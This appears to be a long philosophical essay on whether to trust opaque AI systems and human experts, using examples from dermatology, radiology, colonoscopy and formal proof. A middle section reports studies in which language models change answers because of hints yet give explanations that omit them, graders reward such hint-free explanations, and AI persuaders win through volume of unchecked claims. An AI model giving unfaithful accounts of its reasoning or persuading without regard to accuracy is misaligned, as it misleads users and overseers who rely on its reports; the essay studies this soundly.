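In mathematics, there's a way to check an answer that doesn't depend on other judges agreeing with it. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes how researchers used a neural network to study knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by its geometry and also by algebraic quantities such as its signature, and they suspected that the two were connected. The network predicted signatures from geometric measurements with 78 percent accuracy, against 25 percent for guessing. The researchers worked out which three measurements mattered most, guessed a formula, found exceptions and corrected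 it. They ended up with a theorem saying that, for some fixed number c and every knot K of a certain type,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, and the slope, the volume and the injectivity radius (inj) are geometric quantities. The mathematicians then proved the theorem in the ordinary way. Duede argues that the network's opacity was harmless because nobody used its output to justify the result.

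In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi wants to make this a general rule for science. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake eating its tail. The dream wasn't evidence for the structure, and chemists didn't need it to be. Mizrahi thinks scientists may likewise get ideas from opaque AI, but shouldn't use it to test or justify them. This rule is close to the exception Koskinen makes for hypotheses, and it works well as long as people can do the testing.

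Some proofs are too long for people to check. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and another mathematician, Percy Heawood, found a mistake in it 11 years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by reducing it to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked in about 1,200 hours. Some mathematicians and philosophers were unhappy with a proof that no person could read in full.

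Thomas Hales had a similar difficulty with the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. He announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a dozen referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of the computer calculations.

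Hales and a team then rewrote the proof for proof assistants, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The part of the program that does the final checking can be quite short, so other programmers can inspect it closely. The team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had rewritten the proof of the four-colour theorem in this way in 2005.

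A checking run of this kind has far too many steps for anyone to follow, so it is opaque by Humphreys's definition. People worry much less about it than about a mole classifier because they know what each step does and why a chain of these steps can't lead from true statements to a false one. This suggests that a computation's length is not what makes an opaque system hard to accept. Mizrahi's rule therefore also has to allow computers to justify results when they work by rules that people understand.

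An opaque AI system can therefore supply a proof without anyone having to trust the system. If a proof assistant accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how the system found it or whether the system is usually right. But someone still has to understand what the theorem says. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle produced a machine-checked solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out an important condition in some of his papers, and the system solved the easier version that resulted. The proof was correct, but it didn't settle the question that interested mathematicians.

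This kind of checking may soon be necessary because there is so much to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it hasn't made public. Many include proofs for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and OpenAI says the results without them could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to confirm or reject those results. When a manuscript includes a Lean proof, a computer can check the steps while mathematicians concentrate on whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. They have to referee the other manuscripts in the usual way, and a dozen referees spent four years on Hales's proof alone.

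### How many fields have a check like this?

Some other tasks are hard to do but easy to check, whether an expert or an AI did them. Finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can take a computer years, but anyone can multiply them to see whether they are right. A school can check in minutes that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once.

People can partly check software that an AI writes. Tests catch many errors, but only for the inputs that someone thought to try. A proof can cover every input if engineers first write down exactly what the program should do. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. The proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the written description was what users needed. For most programs nobody writes such a description, though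 AI systems that can produce long proofs may make writing one worthwhile.

A doctor cannot prove from axioms that a mole is harmless. Laboratories check only the moles that surgeons remove, and the pathologists in Elmore's study often disagreed about early cancers. To check every "benign" label, surgeons would have to operate on all the patients the classifier was supposed to spare.

Checks on an AI's work are weakest in hiring and sentencing, where people disagree about what a correct answer would be. Experts in those fields check one another's work mainly by examining the reasons for it. An appeal court can overturn a sentence because the judge relied on something irrelevant, but it can't reject a risk score on those grounds unless someone can find out what the score depended on.

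## What does it add to be able to question the expert?

An appeal judge who reads the reasons for a sentence knows the law as well as the judge who wrote them. A patient who asks her dermatologist why he wants to remove her mole has no medical training and may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, but many of her questions are still useful.

### What a patient's questions do

Suppose the dermatologist thinks the mole is harmless, and the patient asks whether it matters that the mole began to itch in the summer. The dermatologist didn't know about the itching, and it may change his mind. Patients have much of the evidence doctors need. In a British study of 80 new outpatients, published in 1975, John Hampton and colleagues had physicians record a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and hearing the patient's story, before any examination or test. This diagnosis matched the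 final one in 66 cases. Dermatologists rely more on looking, but one photograph doesn't show how fast a mole has grown or whether the patient's mother had melanoma.

Questions can also bring out doubts and options that the expert hasn't mentioned. If the patient asks whether he has seen many moles like hers, he may admit that he hasn't and send her to someone who has. If she asks about the scar, he may learn that she would rather photograph the mole again in three months, an option he left out because most of his patients want a suspicious mole gone.

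All this depends on the doctor listening. Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel recorded 74 visits to American doctors and reported in 1984 that the doctors interrupted the patient's opening account in 69 percent of the visits, after 18 seconds on average.

Questioning experts is less useful for exposing frauds. Hardwig thought it would expose only the more obvious quacks, because a layperson who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would have to know what doctors know to be sure. Technical language makes frauds harder to spot. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 people in which, under some conditions, jargon made an explanation more satisfying even though people understood it less well.

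Hardwig also held that the expert has to judge whether a layperson's objection is any good, so a patient may have to drop an objection that still seems right to her. This is true of objections to the expert's medical reasoning, but not of objections about the itching or the scar, which she knows more about than he does. An objection can also help even when she can't assess it. If she asks why he is worried about the left shoulder when her own doctor was worried about the right one, he can look again and realise he has examined the wrong mole. Her question helps because he is competent to see why it matters. She can't put such a question to a classifier that outputs only a label.

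### When explaining makes experts worse

A demand for reasons can also do harm. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops a criticism that the philosopher Onora O'Neill made in her 2002 BBC lectures. Experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't follow, either because the reasons are technical or because the expert relies on tacit knowledge, as chick sexers do. If outsiders insist on reasons they can understand, they put pressure on experts to find some. Nguyen describes three effects, which might look like this in a skin clinic:

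- Deception: the dermatologist still recognises melanomas by eye, but writes "irregular border" in the notes because the form has a box for it.
- Limitation: he removes only the moles he can justify from the checklist, and leaves a small, evenly coloured one that looks wrong to him.
- Guidance: he starts to decide by the checklist, and so examines moles as a student would.

Nguyen's own examples come from institutions that answer to the public. Charity Navigator long rated American charities by how little they spent on overhead. Donors could easily understand this measure, but it pushed charities to employ too few people to do their work well. A single patient has much less power over her dermatologist. She can also accept an honest answer such as "I can't say exactly, but I've seen thousands of these and this one bothers me", which would look bad in an audit. Nguyen's argument is therefore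 much stronger against published scores and compulsory written justifications than against conversation. Even for scores and written justifications, he doesn't want to abolish transparency, because it exposes bias and corruption as well as inhibiting skill.

Defenders of opaque AI can use this argument too. Limiting a classifier to features that patients understand could reduce its accuracy, much as the checklist would reduce the dermatologist's. But the argument is also a reason to be wary of systems that offer explanations, because developers can train a system to produce explanations people like without changing how it reaches its answers.

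### Do a chatbot's explanations give its real reasons?

A hospital could attach a language model to its mole classifier so that patients could ask about their results. The language model could define terms, take into account that the mole itches and suggest seeing a doctor. But if it is a separate program, it has no more access than the nurse does to what led the classifier to label the mole "benign", so its explanation of the label would be a guess.

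A single model that both makes the judgment and answers questions about it is a better candidate. Researchers have tested whether such models give faithful explanations, meaning ones that state what produced the answer. Their usual method resembles Nisbett and Wilson's work on people. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

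In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by showing them example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) for new questions, and hints of this kind cut their accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations supported the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since built reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer.

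Reasoning models did better on the same kind of test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When this changed the answer, the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59 percent of the time, against 7 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary model. But in another test, a user replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked, "Are you sure?" When models changed their answers after that, their explanations almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason. A worried patient who asks this sort of question might take the new answer for a second opinion when it partly reflects her own doubt.

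Chua and Evans suspected that ordinary chatbots do worse because developers often train them with an automatic grader that scores the whole response, including the explanation. When they used GPT-4o as such a grader, it preferred explanations that left out the hint. They call this indirect evidence because they couldn't test the graders that companies actually use. If they are right, training can produce something like Nguyen's deception effect, with a neat justification replacing a messier true one.

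The largest recent test is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints written into the question changed the answer 10,276 times. By the main measure, the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Larger models weren't consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

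| What the hint claimed | How often the working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models therefore disclosed an influence least often when it was an earlier answer or an authority's opinion, the two influences most likely to arise in a consultation.

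These percentages depend on how researchers measure them. When Young used a different method to judge the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent. His figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, whereas a team at Anthropic, using less explicit hints, had reported 39 percent in 2025. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit explanations of this kind, partly because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

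Young also searched for words connected with the hints, a cruder method. He found them in the working about 87.5 percent of the time but in the final answer only about 28.6 percent. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Companies often hide the working or show only a summary, so a patient may read only the part least likely to mention the real influence.

Explanations can still be useful without being completely faithful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered. Seeing its explanation of the first answer corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations also helped human participants make such predictions, and made them more confident. Such explanations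 are more useful to a hospital that wants to know how a system treats similar patients than to a patient who wants to know whether its answer about one mole is right.

### A good talker

Goldman's novice, who watches two experts argue, might reasonably favour the one who has an answer to every objection. But Goldman was wary of judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, because a smooth expert may just be a practised speaker, as debaters and well-coached witnesses are.

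AI systems are now better than expert debaters at persuading people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

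The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The total number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

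The topics were political, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a hospital presumably wouldn't do. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a patient decides about her mole within days. A quick, confident reply full of facts is also what she would hope for from a good doctor, and a language model can produce one whether or not its judgment is sound.

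Suppose a dermatologist is right about 90 percent of moles. When a patient asks for his reasons, he gives a clear account in 90 percent of the cases he has judged correctly but only half of those he has got wrong, because he is often unsure about them. If he gives a clear account, the chance that he is right is

(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.81 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 94%.

Suppose a chatbot is also right 90 percent of the time, but gives a clear account in 99 percent of the cases it gets right and 97 percent of those it gets wrong. After a clear account, the chance that it is right is 0.891 ÷ 0.988, or about 90.2 percent, so the patient has learned almost nothing by asking.

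The numbers are only illustrative, and a doctor who bluffs well would be no better than the chatbot. The experiments with swapped photographs showed that people can explain, with complete confidence, choices they never made, so a dermatologist's fluency is weak evidence too. But when he hesitates or says he would like a colleague to look, the patient learns something about how sure he is. A developer could try to make a chatbot express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, and a hospital could check whether it does by comparing its expressions of doubt with its errors.

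In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) worry that seeing a model's step-by-step working makes people view the system as a mind that reasons, and that they defer to it if they also believe it is cleverer than they are. They ran no experiment of their own but cite several. In one, when an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

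Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for their reasons. That seems too strong, given the evidence that explanations help people predict what a model will do. It would be enough for a hospital not to count a model's explanation as a reason to believe its result. A patient could still ask a chatbot what "dysplastic" means, or which facts about her it took into account.

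### Changing the photograph instead of asking

She might also ask what would have changed the result. A dermatologist could reply that he would have left the mole alone if it had been the same size a year ago. This is a counterfactual explanation, because it describes a change to the case that would have changed the outcome. Unlike most explanations, a counterfactual about a machine's decision is easy to check, by making the change and running the system again.

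*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers first ran each model on every combination of allowed values, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. Then they asked the model to alter a particular case so that its prediction would be different.

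The models usually suggested changes to the input that reversed the prediction, but these were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they mostly suggested changes that were too small. On a similar task about income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 percent when the models were asked for the smallest change. Later models may do better. Even then, a small change that works may only show that the model relies on something a doctor would ignore, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how much a model's changes overlap with the evidence that people had marked as important.

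A hospital doesn't need the system to answer the question. Suppose a mole classifier gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1 and labels anything above 0.40 suspicious. A clinic gets a score of 0.62 for the patient's mole, and a technician tries some changes:

| Photograph | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | suspicious |
| Turned upside down | 0.60 | suspicious |
| Taken again a minute later | 0.57 | suspicious |
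| Dark patch in the mole lightened | 0.55 | suspicious |
| Surgeon's pen mark beside the mole cropped out | 0.21 | benign |

Even without an explanation from the classifier, the clinic now knows that the label depended on the ink. It should wipe off the ink and repeat the test, or have a dermatologist decide. If lightening the dark patch had changed the label and removing the ink had not, a dermatologist could at least say that the label depended on something relevant to melanoma.

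Pen marks have caused this problem in practice. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg used 107 harmless moles to test a classifier already sold in Europe. It wrongly flagged 17 of them when the skin was clean, 58 when there were pen marks on the skin, and 3 when the researchers cropped the marked photographs to show little but the mole. Surgeons often mark suspicious moles, so the classifier had probably learned to associate ink with melanoma.

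The method has limits besides the need to think of the right change. A photograph with a patch painted out may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the score may change because of the editing rather than the missing feature. Two features can also hide each other's influence. If a pen mark and a ruler are each enough to keep the score above 0.40, it stays above 0.40 until the technician removes both. With a language model, he has to run each version several times, since the answer can vary by chance. He should also start a new conversation each time, as Mayne and colleagues did, because a model's earlier answer may influence its next one.

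The method also does not show whether the label is right, since a classifier could respond only to the mole and still misclassify it.

The patient can't run these tests herself, so she relies on someone else to choose the changes and report what happened. Zeynep Pamuk similarly argues in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* that counterfactual explanations of government algorithms promise to empower people but leave them dependent on experts. The clinic could reduce the patient's dependence by publishing the changes it tries and how often each one alters a label, so that dermatologists elsewhere could suggest others it had missed.

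## Should an expert's verdict replace one's own judgment?

Suppose a patient thinks her mole is probably cancerous because it has grown since the spring and her mother had melanoma, but her dermatologist tells her it is harmless. She could set her reasons aside and believe him, or she could treat his opinion as strong evidence and weigh it with the growth and the family history. Hardwig advises deferring to experts but doesn't specify which of these she should do. A dermatologist faces the same choice when a classifier outputs a label he disagrees with.

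### Setting one's own reasons aside

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority favours setting one's own judgment aside. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her hurry or the cost of a ticket. Raz thought the normal way to justify an authority was to show that people act better on their own reasons by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

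Linda Zagzebski extended this theory to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the book's central claim, the preemption thesis. An authority's belief that p gives a person a reason to believe p that replaces her other reasons about p rather than adding to them. She still remembers those reasons but stops counting them. Zagzebski thinks this is justified when the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

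An authority in this sense doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski says GPS systems can be authoritative, though she thinks human authority is stronger because it involves trust between people. Her view therefore covers an accurate classifier more easily than Hardwig's formula, which requires someone with good reasons.

She relies mainly on Raz's track-record argument. Suppose a patient would answer 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and her doctor 90, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions, and the doctor will be right on 36 of those. If the patient always adopts his answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a third of the disagreements, she gains 2 correct answers and loses 12, so her total falls to 80.

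Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats predicted whether a green or a red light would flash. When green flashed 75 percent of the time, the rats always chose green and were right 75 percent of the time. The people chose green about 75 percent of the time, so they were right only about 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that a layperson has a third option, suspending judgment in some of the cases where she and the expert disagree. Zagzebski replied that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that the layperson should follow him in that. In the example, a patient who suspended judgment on all 42 disagreements would avoid 6 false beliefs but miss 36 true ones. She would be better off only if avoiding false beliefs mattered much more to her than having true ones.

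### Experts as advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey argues that we should never set aside our own reasons in favor of an expert's verdict, however good the expert is. She defends a total evidence view, on which an expert's testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh with everything else we know.

One of Lackey's objections concerns a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski answers that the patient trusts her belief that this is too many pills more than her judgment that the doctor is an authority, so she can stop treating him as one. Lackey replies that the patient can reach this conclusion only by comparing his instruction with what she already knows, which is a way of weighing his judgment against her own.

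Lackey also points out that the track-record argument supports always following the expert, which a person can do without discarding her own reasons, by giving his opinion enough weight to always outweigh them. Lackey thinks an even better policy is to follow the expert except when one is certain that he is wrong. That policy improves a patient's record only if her certainty is reliable. A patient can reliably tell that her doctor has examined the wrong shoulder, but one who feels certain after reading a website would probably do worse by overruling him.

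Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer based only on a colleague's brief mention of the diagnosis. Matilda may know that the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on an opaque classifier's label is in a similar position, except that she has no colleague to ask for the reasons.

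Lackey considers Hardwig's objection that many laypeople have nothing to weigh. She answers that they still have evidence about the expert's reliability, and that his testimony may be such strong evidence that they almost have to accept it. A complete novice should therefore believe nearly the same thing on either view. The two views differ more when the person deferring also knows something about the subject.

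### When a doctor and a system disagree

Suppose half the patients sent for a wrist X-ray have a fracture. A doctor reads each X-ray correctly 80 percent of the time and an AI system 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a fracture, and their errors are independent. Of 1,000 patients, we would expect:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

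They disagree about 260 patients, and the system is right about 180 of them (69 percent). They agree about 740 patients, and both are right about 720 of them (97 percent).

On either view, the doctor should adopt the system's answer every time, and she will be right about 900 patients. If she lets its answer replace her own reasons, she should be 90 percent confident in it in each case. If she weighs its answer with her own reading, she should be 97 percent confident in it when the two agree and 69 percent when they don't. The 90 percent figure is correct on average, but it doesn't show which patients' answers are more doubtful.

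This matters if the hospital can ask another doctor, who is also right 80 percent of the time and makes independent errors. She doesn't need to read the 740 X-rays on which the system and the first doctor agree, because their answer would still be right 90 percent of the time if she disagreed with it. She should read the other 260, and the hospital should go with whichever answer she supports. This gives the right answer for 208 of those patients instead of 180.

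A defender of preemption could say that disagreement between two authorities is a reason to consult another, but the doctor can notice the disagreement only if she forms an opinion and treats it as informative. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), the philosopher Christoph Jäger criticises preemption for its results when the two already agree. In the example, replacing the doctor's reasons with the system's verdict would deny her the extra confidence that agreement justifies. The size of that increase depends on how independent their judgments are, so the 97 percent would be lower if she and the system tended to make the same mistakes.

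A patient's opinion about her own X-ray makes much less difference. If she is right 55 percent of the time, the system will still be right in 88 percent of their disagreements, close to the 90 percent she would assume if she ignored her own opinion.

### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange accepts that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities but denies that their outputs should replace our reasons. He argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

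Experts don't know everything the layperson knows. Lange thinks an AI system's success may lead people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. This is a real danger with a chatbot, but less of one with a mole classifier, because a patient can easily learn that it received only a photograph.

Another objection is that preemption, or replacing one's own judgment with an expert's, can trap people in bad communities. Lackey's example is someone raised among white supremacists, who may sincerely judge that her teachers know best. Lange says that human authorities sometimes reveal their unreliability through incoherence or hesitation, whereas AI systems show no such signs. This is too strong, because developers can make a classifier output an uncertainty estimate or withhold a label. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested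 withholding labels with clinicians. Withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition.

Lange's last objection is that someone who defers to an opaque output gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. A doctor can often reconstruct how a colleague reached a diagnosis because they share a way of thinking about the subject. But if she replaces her own reasoning with a classifier's label, she has only the label.

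His alternative is to defer to a reliable system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
2. Undermined reliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

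Lange concedes that few current AI systems easily qualify for default deference, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close. He also hopes his conditions will maintain experts' skills, since experts must stay alert for exceptions.

### Could a patient apply these conditions?

A patient with a mole under her toenail could ask whether anyone had tested the classifier on such moles. She probably wouldn't think to ask, but the clinic could print the exclusions on the consent form. Because she sees only one result, she has almost no chance of spotting recurring errors herself. She would depend on the hospital to look for them, including errors concentrated in patients like her, and to tell her about them.

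She can notice when her dermatologist disagrees with the classifier, but to apply the condition she must also know that he is comparably reliable. The condition is a poor guide even for someone who knows how the two compare. In the X-ray example, a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time may not count as comparable to a system that is right 90 percent of the time. Under Lange's rule, the hospital would then defer to the system as usual, although the disagreement has raised the chance that the system is wrong from 10 to 31 percent. A total evidence view should let confidence fall by degrees, but Lange's list only turns deference on or off.

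The novel evidence condition suits a patient best, because she knows things about her mole that the photograph couldn't show. Groups of laypeople have sometimes gone further and successfully challenged credentialed experts on technical questions. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, mentions the AIDS campaigners of ACT UP and the environmental justice movement as examples, and adds that such challenges probably take a lot of organisation and hard work.

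So a patient can usually apply one of the four conditions herself and needs a clinician for the other three. Researchers can test whether clinicians use AI advice well.

### What doctors do with AI advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer and cited sources of a system called CORA, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

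Physicians failed to adopt CORA's answer in 36 percent of cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, and they gave up their own answer in 35 percent of cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer abandoned their own right one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

The researchers' counts are also relevant to the track-record argument, since they imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. The physicians would therefore have done better by adopting its answer every time. Using the citations to decide when to overrule it wouldn't have helped, because when the physician saw no supporting citation, CORA alone was right 50 times and the physician alone 25 times.

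This is the best evidence here for Raz and Zagzebski's view, but the test favored it. Each question contained all the relevant facts, so the physicians could not learn anything from a patient that CORA had not received. Such new evidence is the strongest reason for a doctor to overrule a system.

Doctors have made poor use of good advice in other experiments too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues did improve, whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination still wasn't clearly better than the AI alone.

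Wrong AI advice can make doctors much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong, while very experienced ones rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. A doctor who followed a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time would make many mistakes, so the track-record argument gives her no reason to defer to it.

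People make this error with human advisers too. The same paper cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure made participants stay closer to the AI's suggestions. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protected them from its errors but may also have led them to underuse correct advice. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would probably have the same two effects.

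Rejecting an AI system's advice is no safer than following it when the doctor's own judgment is weak, as it may be in complex cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47 percent of complex sepsis cases. The researchers had picked such cases because their AI model also did poorly on them.

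### Do doctors lose the skill they need?

In the X-ray example, the doctor's opinion was valuable because it showed which patients needed another reading. If her accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, the system would be right in 79 percent of their disagreements instead of 69, so a disagreement would be a weaker sign that the system was wrong. If she got used to copying the system, there would be no disagreements.

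The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't randomise anyone, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Sánchez treats the drop as a signal to investigate, not an established effect.

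Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
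| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the trial had only 13 doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest decline.

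Doctors who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill at all. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies. They looked back at the records of only six doctors, so this is weak evidence too.

A hospital could check its own doctors by switching the AI off for a random share of examinations and tracking what the doctors find. Patients examined without it would be worse off, particularly those whose doctors were still learning, since in Norway it was the less experienced doctors who found more polyps with AI.

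## Does trusting an expert's opinion mean accepting the expert's decision?

A patient who takes her dermatologist's word that a mole is cancerous can still refuse to have it removed. In most familiar cases of deference, the expert gives advice and the person who gets it decides what to do. But if a bank's software scores a loan applicant as a bad risk, she doesn't get the money, whether or not she believes the score. Someone whose disability benefit stops is in the same position, and so is a prisoner whose parole board turns him down.

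The argument for opaque AI moves between these situations without marking the change, since only its last line is about accepting a decision.

### Why a correct diagnosis doesn't settle the treatment

Believing an expert's opinion does not determine what to do about it, even when the patient decides for herself. Durán and Jongsma, who drew this distinction for chemotherapy doses, also apply it to an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Among doctors who accept a high-risk prediction and are trying to be safe, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

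The mole case shows how people can agree on the facts and rightly do different things. Let p be the probability that the mole is cancerous, C the harm of an unnecessary removal, and B the benefit of removing a cancer instead of leaving it. Removal is the better choice, on average, if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C).

Suppose one patient thinks B is 50 times as large as C. She should have the mole removed if the chance of cancer is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. Another patient, a fashion model with a mole on her cheek, thinks B is only 10 times as large as C, so her cut-off is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If a dermatologist tells both that the chance is 5 percent, and both believe him, the first should choose surgery and the second should probably wait and have the mole checked again. A better classifier might give a more accurate estimate of the chance of cancer,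 but it couldn't determine how large B is relative to C for each patient.

A system that outputs only a recommendation has value judgments built into it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an opaque system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The doctor and patient can't find out whether the recommendation assumes that the patient would put up with a lot of pain to live a little longer. Even a diagnosis can contain a value judgment, because somebody has to decide what counts as a healthy body.

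Durán and Jongsma had already considered a version of this worry, and they blame the lack of choice instead of the opacity. A system could list several treatments, and the doctor could discuss the risks of each with the patient. This is a good answer if the list includes each treatment's likely effects, because the patient can apply her own values to them without knowing how the system calculated the figures. It is a worse answer if she gets only a ranking, because a ranking depends on how the effects were weighted, which she can't see. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma agreed that how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions "is still an open question".

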